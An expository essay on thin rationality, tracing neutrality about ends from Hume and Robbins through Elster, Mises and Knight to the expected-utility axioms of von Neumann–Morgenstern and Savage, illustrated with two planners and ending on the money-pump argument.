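# Thin Rationality in Economics and Decision Theory and Its Neutrality About Ends

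## What is thin rationality?

Thin rationality is the view that an agent is rational if its beliefs and preferences are consistent and its actions serve them. Economists use "rational" in roughly this sense, as do decision theorists, who study formally how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Political scientists and a growing number of sociologists have borrowed it from them. The view is called "thin" because it includes no test of the agent's goals.

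Suppose one planner wants to build a hospital in a town that has none. She compares three sites and chooses the second cheapest because the cheapest floods. Another planner wants to ruin a business rival. He learns that the rival's largest loan falls due in March, and hires away the two employees on whom the March deliveries depend. If neither planner holds contradictory beliefs or passes over a better method for a worse one, they are equally rational on the thin conception. Someone who holds that conception can still think the second planner a far worse man, but would not call him irrational for wanting to ruin his rival. He would be less rational than she is if he carelessly hired away the wrong employees, just as she would be less rational if she knowingly built on the flood plain, because each would then be using a worse method to reach their goal.

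### Elster's definition

The label "thin" comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Rationality*, the opening chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He was following the political philosopher John Rawls, who used "thin theory of the good" for a deliberately minimal account of what people want whatever else they want. Elster's thin theory leaves the agent's beliefs and desires unexamined except for logical consistency. The beliefs must be consistent with one another, as must the desires, and both must be consistent with the action they are reasons for.

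The second planner's beliefs would be inconsistent if he thought both that his rival's loan falls due in March and that his rival has no debts. Desires can be inconsistent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can sell her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She then has A again but is thirty cents poorer. The example depends on her being willing to keep paying, but we can see that there is a problem with her ranking without judging the merits of the stamps.

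In an assessment of Elster's work, *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the fit between desires and action. In the strong version, the action must be the best way to realize the desire, given the agent's beliefs; in the weak version, it need only be one way to do so. Economists nearly always mean the strong version. Their textbook consumer ranks every possible basket of goods and picks the best one she can afford. Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which the agent settles for an option that is good enough, still has the agent act for reasons but doesn't require the best option. Mongin argues that optimization goes beyond what consistency requires, and he seems right. The distinction makes no difference for the two planners, since either version applies to both in the same way.

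Elster thought the thin theory required too little. His broad theory also requires that beliefs and desires be rational in a more substantive sense. He finds this fairly easy to spell out for beliefs. They must be based on the available evidence, and forming them well is a matter of judgment. He finds desires harder, and works from the suggestion that autonomy is for desires what judgment is for beliefs. The fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour may have consistent preferences and still fall short of this standard, because his preference is adaptive, meaning it is shaped by what he takes to be available.

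Even the broad theory does not require desires to be moral. In a passage that Mongin quotes, Elster places it between the thin theory and a full theory of the true and the good. He writes that consistency is too weak a test for beliefs or desires, but that requiring rational beliefs to be true or rational desires to be ethically good would be too strong. So the man who wants to ruin his rival might pass the broad test as well, provided that the wish is really his own.

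The line between thin and broad rationality has shifted on the side of belief since Elster first drew it. Elster's chapter in Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000) sets out three conditions of what he takes to be the standard model of rationality in modern social science. The action must be the best means of satisfying the agent's desires given his beliefs, the beliefs must be well grounded in the information he has, and he must have put a sensible amount of effort into gathering information. To show that the first condition is not enough, Elster describes a man who wants to kill someone and believes that the best way is to make a doll of his victim and stick a pin through it. The man meets the first condition when he pierces the doll, but Elster thinks hardly anyone would be satisfied with calling him rational on that basis. He puts the fault in the belief, which is transparently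 ill founded, and treats as a separate matter the fact that the desire to kill may be immoral.

The standard model has adopted the part of the broad theory that deals with beliefs, but not the part that deals with desires. A theorist can set strict standards for evidence and still be neutral about ends, which means not counting any end as more or less rational than another because of its content. Most of the argument over thin rationality has been about this neutrality.

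### Ends, means and preferences

An end is something an agent pursues, and a final end is one the agent pursues for its own sake. The hospital may be a final end for the first planner, or she may want it because people have been dying on the road to the next town. Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to the ends one has. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to do nothing toward quitting.

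Philosophers usually count any action that helps bring about an end as a means, while in everyday speech the word often refers to a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes actions that cause the end, such as flicking a switch to light a room, and actions that are part of the end, such as playing one measure of a sonata in order to play the whole piece. Registering for a conference is a means to attending it because it meets a precondition. A vaccination can be a means to finishing the school year because it removes a possible obstacle. An action can be a means even if it is not certain to work.

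A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another. Economists have largely replaced talk of ends with talk of preferences, which cover more cases. A company can aim at profit and a general at victory, but people choose many things that serve no further goal anyone could name. In Elster's example, which Mongin repeats, a person takes an apple because he prefers the apple, and we need not add that he took it to maximize some sensation of taste.

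A thin theorist cannot criticize a single preference on its own. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2023) imagines a man called Peter who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to a portion of carrots. If Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy, the two preferences are inconsistent, presumably because he knows that mouse droppings would harm his health. He could remove the inconsistency by eating the carrots or by ceasing to care about his health, and consistency alone gives him no reason to choose the first over the second.

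People confuse two questions when they ask what it would be rational to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on instrumental rationality distinguishes what would make an agent's attitudes and actions cohere with one another from what the agent has reason to do. Its example is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for starting it. If he intends to press it, his attitudes cohere. He ought to intend this if reasons come from what a person most strongly desires, but presumably ought not to if they come from what is valuable independently of his desires.

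Thin rationality is a standard of coherence. Economists have a professional reason to consider only coherence, since many of them follow Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 defined economics by the relation between ends and scarce means. Some philosophers go further and hold that once the coherence requirement is met, there is nothing more to say about reasons. The economists are adopting a working method, while the philosophers are making a claim about reason itself, and the same textbook sentence can often express either position.

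### Selfishness, money and actual behaviour

A rational person can have unselfish goals, though people often take "rational" to mean "selfish". In *Rational != Self-interested* ("!=" means "does not equal"), the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) objects to a passage about economics that begins with agents guided by self-interest and ends with agents who "make choices based on their own preferences", as though these were the same. He argues that self-interest is an end and rationality concerns the means, so people can pursue both selfish and unselfish goals rationally or irrationally. The two descriptions are easy to confuse because "my own preferences" can mean all the preferences I have or only those about myself. The hospital planner, for example, acts on her own preferences even though hardly any of them are about herself.

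Elster shows that people can act rationally without being self-interested, and can also act irrationally out of self-interest. Someone who gives to the charity where the money will do the most good is rational and unselfish. An envious person can also be rational, even when sacrificing a great deal to see a neighbour brought down. But a man who concludes that, all things considered, he ought to do the generous thing, and then weakens and does what suits him, acts irrationally out of self-interest. Economists still have a reason to assume self-interest, since it is the simplest hypothesis about motives and so the natural one to try first. But the hypothesis is separate from the thin conception of rationality, so evidence that people are often generous counts only against the hypothesis.

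The confusion with love of money has a slightly different source. Utility, in Hausman's account, is a number that marks where an option stands in someone's ranking. Readers suppose that consumers who "maximize utility" are accumulating something, because firms in economic models typically maximize profit, which is a real quantity that a manager can watch and aim at. Hausman pictures a woman who lists her options on lined paper, with the better ones in higher rows, and then numbers the rows. Any numbers will do as long as they rise up the page. The numbers are not something people want in addition to good health or a faster internet connection. A monk who gives away his inheritance because he ranks poverty above comfort is also maximizing utility.

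Thin rationality is also distinct from the claim that people are rational. Hausman explains that utility theory, as a theory of rationality, concerns how preferences ought to fit together and guide choice. It becomes a theory of behaviour only when someone adds that people more or less conform to it, and psychologists' experiments cast doubt on that added claim. Hausman expects that experimenters could find circular preferences in anybody, given a long and complicated enough series of choices, but he compares these to mistakes in arithmetic, which do not discredit arithmetic. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster describes some work in rational-choice theory as a form of science fiction about ideally rational agents "who have never existed and never will".

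The separation is not complete, though. Elster also holds that we cannot interpret another person's words and actions without presuming that the person is fairly rational. If he is right, experiments can show that people fall short of rationality in many particular ways, but we could not give up the factual claim altogether and still understand other people.

### Hume's finger

Writers usually trace the thin conception to David Hume. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he says that a person does not go against reason by preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Two companion examples get less attention. Hume says it is also not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to prevent the least uneasiness of a stranger, or to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his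 greater. Anyone who reads the finger example as a defence of selfishness has to explain why Hume also includes self-sacrifice for a stranger.

Hume argues that something can be contrary to reason only if it misrepresents its object, as a false opinion does. Passions, his word for desires and emotions generally, represent nothing. He says his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. So a passion cannot be contrary to reason, although a judgment that comes with it can. People may call a passion unreasonable only loosely, either when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, Hume insists that the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion.

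Scholars dispute how much of the modern view Hume held, and the passage differs from it in two ways. Consistent preferences are central to the economists' conception of rationality, but neither of Hume's two senses of unreasonableness involves a conflict among passions. Hume also counts a false supposition as a fault, whereas Elster requires only that a belief be well grounded in the available information, and a well-grounded belief can still be false.

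Suppose a friend wants to talk the second planner out of ruining his rival and may use only the criticisms that the thin conception allows. She can show him that two of his beliefs contradict each other. She can remind him that he would rather keep his own firm than see his rival's fail, and that the scheme will make him lose his firm. She can argue that hiring away two employees will not ruin the rival. On the standard model, she can add that he has ignored the evidence in front of him. If she follows Hume, she can also check whether his wish depends on a false supposition. Perhaps the planner hates his rival for a fraud that somebody else committed. Hume observes that his own longing for a fruit ceases once someone convinces him that he was wrong about its taste, and the planner's hatred might also cease once he learns of his mistake.

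If he still has the wish after all this, she has no grounds left for calling him irrational. She may be sure that the end is both petty and cruel, but she cannot call it irrational for that reason. Nor can she call it irrational on the grounds that he would be happier without it, since he may know that and still prefer to see the man ruined.

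## Why does economics take ends as given?

If someone wants to ruin a rival, economists can say what he would have to give up to do it, but as economists they do not call the wish mistaken. The usual justification comes from *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) by Lionel Robbins, who taught at the London School of Economics. Robbins defined economics as the science of "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses" and concluded that it is neutral between ends. His definition is still common in introductory textbooks, as Laera (2025) notes in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions*.

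### Orchestras, wars and a parrot

Robbins wanted to replace an older definition of economics as the study of the causes of material welfare. He had learned it as a student from Edwin Cannan's textbook. *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay* (Howson 2004) draws on his notebooks, which show that he still taught a version of it to first-year students in 1926–27 as a first approximation. He later wrote "No No" beside the passage. By his own account, his doubts began when he had to teach army officers the economics of war. His lectures relied on the analysis he had been learning for years, but Cannan had deliberately excluded war from the subject. Robbins also liked concerts and the theatre, which had an economic side but nothing to do with material welfare. He had reached his own definition by the end of 1928.

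The *Essay* turns these puzzles into arguments. A sewage collector's work contributes to material welfare and an orchestral player's doesn't, yet the same theory explains the wages of both. The player's wages don't necessarily buy material welfare either, since the player may spend them on a seat at the theatre. Cannan had called the political economy of war "a contradiction in terms", but Robbins doubts that anyone could organise a modern war without economics.

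Cannan's definition of economics as the study of material welfare looks most plausible for Robinson Crusoe alone on his island. He pursues material welfare when he digs potatoes but not when he talks to his parrot. But if he were rescued and talked to the parrot on stage for a living, the conversations would earn an income and so have an economic side, whether he spent the money on potatoes or philosophy. Even on the island, he has to divide twenty-four hours between the potatoes and the parrot. This is an ordinary economic problem, and half of it lies outside Cannan's definition. Robbins thought this was reason enough to abandon the definition, and it seems the most damaging of his objections because it applies even where there is no market.

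### When does a choice have an economic aspect?

Crusoe has to economise because he wants both income and leisure, he can't have as much of either as he would like, he can spend his time on either, and he wants one more than the other. Robbins generalises this into four conditions: there are several ends, the time and means for achieving them are limited, the time and means have alternative uses, and the ends differ in importance.

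He shows what happens when one of the conditions fails. Someone with two ends and ample means for both has nothing to economise. The manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or keep it for later, there was no decision to make about its use. And someone with two equally important ends and the means for only one would be stuck, like the ass in the fable between two equally attractive bundles of hay.

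Robbins left the condition that ends differ in importance out of the 1932 edition as an unnecessary refinement. He added it in 1935 because the theory of value depends on people ranking their ends. His example of the ass stuck between two equally attractive bundles of hay is a poor argument for the condition, since a person who ranks two ends equally can toss a coin and still gives one of them up. The theory requires only that people can rank their ends, and a ranking can contain ties.

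Robbins calls the old definition "classificatory" because it sorts activities into economic ones and others. He calls his own "analytical" because it picks out an aspect that any activity has to the extent that doing it means giving up something else one wants. Growing potatoes and writing philosophy both have this aspect.

Scarcity affects the pursuit of almost any end, whereas studying only the pursuit of material welfare would tie economics to one kind of end. Robbins imagines a community devoted to gross pleasures that turns ascetic after a visit from Savonarola, the puritanical Florentine friar. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can explain both changes without new concepts, since the townspeople still have to divide their time, now between prayer and good works rather than between orgies and sleep. Even making money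 isn't an "economic end" for Robbins, because people normally want money for what they can buy with it. He thinks only the ways of achieving an end can be economical or uneconomical, not the end itself.

Robbins's definition implies that economic analysis applies to any end, noble or base, but it doesn't bar economists from judging which ends are noble. Someone could study how scarcity limits every pursuit and also grade the pursuits. To rule out such judgments, Robbins needs a separate argument about facts and values, which he gives in his last chapter.

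### What does Robbins mean by "rational"?

Robbins's first edition said little directly about rational conduct. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson reproached him for not limiting economics to conduct that was "sensible", and in 1935 he added a section in reply. He points out that people use "rational" in different senses, and that economics does not assume conduct is rational in the sense of being ethically appropriate. Economists take account of what individuals value, but whether these are "valuable valuations" is outside their subject.

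If "rational" means consistent, economics does assume rationality, but only in places. Robbins's example is the proposition that in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by rearranging their purchases, the relative importance of goods to a buyer matches their relative prices. To derive this, an economist must assume that the buyer's preferences are consistent, unlike those of the stamp collector who paid for a series of trades and ended up with the original stamp.

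Robbins allows exceptions even here. A shopper may leave some of her preferences inconsistent because sorting them out would take more time and attention than it was worth. He calls this "the marginal utility of not bothering about marginal utility". Marginal utility is the value to someone of a little more of a thing. He also thinks economists can explain what happens when people are inconsistent without such a reason. For example, voters often want consumers to have their demands met as fully as possible and also want tariffs that keep out foreign goods, but exchange and production continue.

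Robbins treats complete consistency as a simplifying assumption, like perfect foresight, that lets an economist study one tendency in isolation before returning to more complicated cases. He says fully consistent conduct may be only a tiny part of all conduct. But he accepts that economics arguably requires some rationality in a weaker sense, in which "rational" just means purposive, since without purposes there would be no ends for scarce means to serve.

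The *Essay* is as neutral about ends as any later version of the thin conception, but it is less strict about consistency and does not equate it with rationality throughout.

In the final chapter, Robbins uses "rational" in yet another way. Rationality in choice, he writes, is "choice with complete awareness of the alternatives rejected". His example is a citizen who supports a tariff to protect farming because she sees the benefit to farmers and hasn't considered the effects on anyone else. Her preferences may be consistent, but she doesn't know what she is choosing. He also describes a government that pursues stable prices and stable exchange rates at once, although economic conditions are changing at different speeds in different countries. Robbins says the government can pursue either but can't rationally pursue both, because the two are incompatible in those circumstances.

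This requires more knowledge than consistency does, but it still doesn't test the end. Robbins says that if citizens know everything a tariff will cost them and still want it in order to preserve the countryside, nobody can call their decision uneconomical or irrational.

### Can economists judge ultimate valuations?

Two British economists, Ralph Hawtrey and J. A. Hobson, thought economics should judge whether people's values are valid as well as take them into account. Robbins answered that economics deals with ascertainable facts, and ethics with values and obligations. For example, we can find out how much pork people will buy at various prices by asking them or by watching them in the market. But no such inquiry could verify that it is wrong to value pork, even though that belief has greatly influenced how whole peoples behave.

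Robbins also has a practical reason for keeping questions about ends apart from questions about effects: it lets people settle the disputes that evidence can settle. He imagines Hawtrey as secretary to a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. The committee would probably never agree on a document about the ethics of usury, but it might at least produce a majority report on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting".

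Robbins's separation of economics from ethics is less restrictive than some of his critics supposed. An economist may adopt a value as a premise and work out which policies would serve it. Robbins also hopes that economists will think long and widely about ethics, just as botanists may have views on how to lay out a garden. Hobson complained that Robbins had cut economic values off from human ones. Robbins replied that he had done what Hobson always wanted, by removing from economics any presumption that market valuations are ethically respectable. Even if a price system satisfies demand more fully than any alternative, it may not be desirable.

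The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, to whom Robbins acknowledged a special debt, made a stronger claim. In *Human Action* (1949), he says that it is "nonsensical" to apply the words "rational" and "irrational" to ultimate ends. He allows that "irrational" can describe whatever our thinking can't analyse or reduce to something further. In that sense every ultimate end is irrational, and a man who aims to be as rich as Croesus is neither more nor less rational than a Buddhist monk who aims at poverty. Robbins notes that when Mises elsewhere calls all conduct rational, Mises means only that it has a purpose, unlike a merely vegetative reaction.

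Mises is right that nobody can justify an ultimate end as a means to something else, since it would then not be ultimate. But he needs a further premise to show that there is no other way to assess it. He could reply that his opponents must explain what the other way is. The critics he has in mind call an end "rational" when it is material well-being, and so they are merely promoting one end over others.

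Robbins claims only that no science can settle an ultimate choice, so he has less to prove than Mises. He comes close to Mises's position when he says that there is "no room for argument" between people who disagree about the morality of taking interest. His case for separating economics from ethics depends partly on whether that remark is true.

### Do people already have the wants they act on?

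Robbins presented his position as one shared by most modern economists, but according to Scarantino, the journals of the 1930s gave the *Essay* a largely negative reception. Knight had already published one of the most serious objections to taking wants as given. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922), he argued that a science must be about things that stay the same, and that wants by nature change and grow. The American economist J. M. Clark had observed that one department of a business supplies the desires that its other departments satisfy. Knight agreed that business changes what people want, but he thought that wants would grow in any case.

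He says an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". People strive more to get what they think they ought to want than to satisfy their untutored preferences. What they want now is provisional, as much a means to a new want as the end of an old one.

A woman might go to string quartet recitals she doesn't yet enjoy because she thinks she ought to be someone who does. An economist who looks only at her present tastes in music will not understand why she goes.

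The best defense of Robbins is that he needs only the ranking a person has when she chooses. Knight himself says that something can be constant over a short period but vary over a long one. Robbins also says that economists trace the effects of changes in taste, as in the case of Savonarola. An economist can also count learning to enjoy quartets among a person's ends, and ask how many Thursdays she will give up for it. George Stigler and Gary Becker later tried to explain even such cases without any change in underlying tastes.

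The reply works as an explanation of how she spends her evenings, but less well as an account of her deliberation. Knight argues that someone who compares her wants in order to guide her conduct ends up criticising standards, and that this is very different from comparing quantities she already has. The woman at the recital has to decide whether quartets are worth learning to love, and her existing ranking may not determine the answer. Robbins can leave the origin of her values to psychologists, as he does with everyone's, but she can't decide which values to have by learning what caused the ones she has.

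### Does neutrality conceal an end?

More recent critics say the scheme isn't neutral even on its own terms. In *Ethics and the Science of Economics*, Witztum (2011) argues that Robbins ignores ends by concentrating on minimizing cost, and so implicitly introduces an end, maximizing wealth or means, that is far from ethically neutral.

Robbins has a fairly good answer. Using no more of one's means than an end requires isn't the same as accumulating them, since what is left over can go to other ends, including leisure and prayer. He also doesn't restrict costs and benefits to money. In his example, a customer who buys bread from a baker he has ties to, although a competitor would sell it a little cheaper, isn't wasting money if the baker's happiness matters to him. The objection is stronger against an economist who counts only the price of the bread, and Robbins admits that economists sometimes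 begin with that kind of simplification. Witztum says that the scheme suggests accumulation as an end implicitly "though not inherently", so he and Robbins may not disagree much.

Witztum also argues that Robbins assumes competitive prices will always make people's actions fit together, whatever their ends, which leaves out coordination through cooperation. The *Essay* gives some grounds for disputing this. Robbins says there that some starting points lead to growing oscillations rather than equilibrium, and that townspeople can't wholly protect themselves from infectious disease by acting individually. But he also thinks that economic analysis is most useful where people trade freely, and would hold little interest for the rulers of a closed communist society. So it isn't surprising if economists who followed him paid less attention to cooperation than to markets.

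Laera objects that calling ultimate ends irrational is itself a substantive philosophical position. It favours instrumental reasoning over substantive reasoning, which would examine what is worth pursuing, and the preference is then presented as neutrality. This is a fair criticism of Mises, because his claim about the word "irrational" isn't limited to what economists can establish. His view of reason isn't neutral even if, as a defender could say, he treats all ultimate ends alike and so favours none of them.

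Laera seems to go too far in attributing the same view to Robbins. Robbins says that the ethical sense of "rational" has no place in economic analysis, not that ethical ends are irrational. Laera also says that Robbins's approach excludes the study of incompatible ends, but Robbins thinks that a large part of the purpose of economics is to expose incompatibilities, like the one between stable prices and stable exchange rates.

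But Robbins concedes that economics isn't free of every ultimate valuation. In his closing pages, he says its practical significance depends on the belief that it is desirable to choose with knowledge. Economics would have no point for someone who preferred to surrender to impulse at every moment, and Robbins thinks there could be no argument with such a person. This commitment favours people who want to know what their choices involve over those who would rather not know, but it doesn't favour building a hospital over ruining a rival, since either planner can choose with full knowledge of the costs.

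## What do the axioms of utility theory require of an agent?

Robbins assumed that people can rank their ends. Utility theorists have worked out exactly what conditions a ranking must meet for numbers to represent it. These conditions, called axioms, are the most precise statement we have of what thin rationality requires. None of them refers to what the preferences are for, but some rule out preferences that people would not ordinarily call inconsistent.

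### From pleasure to preference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences, economists used to generally agree that people seek pleasure, and they took utility to be the amount of it. On this view, a woman who preferred tea to coffee did so because tea gave her more pleasure. The theory was not neutral about ends, because it identified utility with one particular end. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that if rationality requires me to maximize my own pleasure, I can never rationally accept less pleasure to make somebody else happier.

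The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. He wanted social scientists to ask only which of two options a person ranks higher. Preference became the basic notion, and utility merely a way of recording it. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued that economists should drop quantities of utility altogether, so that economics would no longer include the theory that people seek pleasure. They still thought of a preference as a state of mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to remove states of mind as well, proposing "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preferences by choices. Under this approach, called revealed preference, a person prefers tea to coffee if she takes tea when she could have had coffee.

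Most economists have not fully followed Samuelson, and he may have changed his mind himself. Philosophers usually reject the pure version of his view for two reasons that Thoma gives. First, if a preference is just a choice, it can't explain the choice. Second, no one could choose against their own preferences, so Elster's man who weakens and does what suits him would count as having preferred it all along.

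Ordinal utility survived, the kind Hausman pictured as numbered rows on lined paper. If an agent has a finite set of options, we can number them this way exactly when the agent can compare every pair and the comparisons form a single order. But such numbers are useless for risky choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Suppose one coin toss decides between options numbered 2 and 4, and another between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Since only the order matters, we can renumber the top option from 5 to 10 without changing the agent's ranking. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second toss looks better.

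### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got a more informative scale in 1944 by considering preferences over lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if she prefers A, and A ∼ B if she is indifferent. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries. The axioms are:

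- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing both options with the same third thing, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

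How much completeness requires depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a choice, everyone satisfies the axiom, because a person facing two options will end up with one of them. If it is a judgment about which option is better, she may not have made one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that an agent should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

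The continuity axiom rules out giving one thing absolute priority over everything else. Imagine a monk who prefers a warm cell to a cold one but won't accept any risk of breaking his vows, however small, to get it. Continuity requires some lottery between "warm cell, vows kept" and "vows broken" to be exactly as good to him as the cold cell with his vows kept. No lottery is, so he violates the axiom. The usual reply is that many people say they would not risk their lives for ten dollars at any odds, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of being run over. This shows that those people have the preferences they deny having, but it doesn't answer a monk who really does stay in the cold cell. The axioms allow him any ends but place some limits on how he may rank them.

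The most famous counterexample to the axioms concerns independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each lottery has a hundred tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets win $2,500, 66 win $2,400 and one wins nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a lottery in which 34 tickets win $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets win $2,500, with the rest winning nothing. Many now choose the lottery for $2,500.

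No assignment of utilities fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, taking the certain sum means that u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400), so 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500). The second choice implies the reverse. Yet people who choose this way can give a sensible reason for it, since the unlucky ticket costs them a sure $2,400 in the first choice, while in the second they would probably have won nothing anyway. Whether they are inconsistent depends partly on how we describe the outcomes.

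### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds, so Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, describe the axioms as necessary and sufficient. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of p(O) × u(O) over its possible outcomes O, where p(O) is the probability of O and u(O) is its utility.

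The proof starts by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as a lottery with some chance of the best outcome and the worst otherwise, and that chance is the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace each prize in any lottery with the equivalent chance of the best outcome. This leaves a lottery over lotteries, which we reduce to a single chance of the best outcome by multiplying and adding probabilities. We can do this because Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent doesn't care whether she faces one draw or several. The resulting chance is the original lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

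The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Because the zero point and the size of the unit have no meaning, we cannot say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, but we can say that the step from C to B is more than twice the step from B to A, since that is true on every permitted scale.

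The hospital planner prefers a full hospital (A) to a day clinic (B), and a day clinic to nothing (C). She is indifferent between getting the clinic for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the hospital and a 30% chance of nothing. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Now two funders make her offers. One will toss a coin to decide between the hospital and the clinic. The other offers an 80% chance of the hospital and a 20% chance of nothing. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the other offer has 0.8. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she will prefer the coin toss. We could equally use utilities of 30, 27 and 20, which rank the offers the same way, at 28.5 and 28.

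The planner who wants to ruin his rival can use the same arithmetic. Let A be the rival's bankruptcy, B the loss of his largest customer, and C his carrying on unharmed. Suppose this planner too is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A with C otherwise. Spreading a rumour is equally likely to bankrupt the rival or to make him lose the customer, while a lawsuit has an 80% chance of bankrupting him and will otherwise do nothing. The rumour scores 0.85 and the lawsuit 0.8, so the axioms require the planner to prefer the rumour. If he preferred the lawsuit, he would make the same mistake as the other planner would by preferring the 80% offer. The axioms refer to outcomes only by letters, so the proof is the same whether A stands for a hospital or a bankruptcy.

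We also can't use the numbers to compare the two planners. B has a utility of 0.7 for each of them, but that doesn't mean she would care about the clinic as much as he would enjoy the lost customer. She might regard all three of her outcomes as matters of life and death, while he is only mildly spiteful.

Thoma concludes that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves should see expected utility theory as at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality.

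### Utility is not a motive

We calculated the 0.85 from the planner's preferences, so it can't be her reason for preferring the coin toss. Like the numbers on Hausman's page, it isn't something she wants.

Thoma calls the view that utility is only a representation of preferences "constructivist". On this view, the advice to maximize expected utility is peculiar, because someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms need only act on them, and someone whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximize. Constructivists therefore take the advice to mean that our preferences should satisfy the axioms, which makes it a requirement of coherence.

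Others are realists, who think that utility measures something in the mind, such as the strength of a desire. On this view, the advice to maximize expected utility has content, since people could learn by introspection how strongly they want various things and still fail to follow it. But realists then need an argument that a rational agent ought to aim at the greatest expected satisfaction of her desires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not supply one, because it shows only that we can represent her as maximizing expected utility. She might think in some quite different way, and we could also represent her differently. The theory would be just as neutral about ends under realism, since a desire to ruin someone also has a strength.

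### Savage derives the probabilities too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent already knows the odds, but the hospital planner usually has to judge for herself how likely it is that the cheapest site will flood. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed a similar method in 1926 without giving a full proof.

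Savage replaces lotteries with acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, building on the cheapest site yields a working hospital if the river stays low and a ruined one if it floods. To find out which of two events an agent thinks more likely, we ask which she would rather bet on for the same prize. If she would rather win $100 if there is a flood than if the spring is dry, she thinks a flood more likely. The inference fails if the prize is a rowing boat, because she would have more use for one in a flood. Savage therefore needs an axiom that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state in which they occur, and another that changing the size of the prize does not change which event she bets on. His "sure-thing principle" serves the same purpose as the independence axiom. It states that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, the agent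 can ignore that state when she compares them.

Given these axioms and some more technical ones, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u with an arbitrary zero and unit, such that the agent ranks every act f by the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over the states s. This result is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but Savage has to assume more to get it. His agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as Thoma's example of an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow.

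Savage's theory restricts beliefs as little as it restricts ends. The man in Elster's example, who sticks a pin in a doll to kill his enemy, could satisfy all the axioms if he assigns a high probability to the doll working and bets accordingly. Elster's requirement that beliefs be well grounded therefore doesn't follow from the axioms.

### Can a trader exploit inconsistent preferences?

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, the series of trades that emptied the stamp collector's purse ten cents at a time. Suppose the hospital planner holds a lease on the Mill site. She prefers Hill to Mill, Station to Hill, and Mill to Station, and will pay $500 to exchange any site for one she prefers. She pays a broker $500 to exchange Mill for Hill, another $500 to exchange Hill for Station, and another $500 to exchange Station for Mill. She then has the lease she started with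 and $1,500 less, and after ten such rounds she has lost $15,000.

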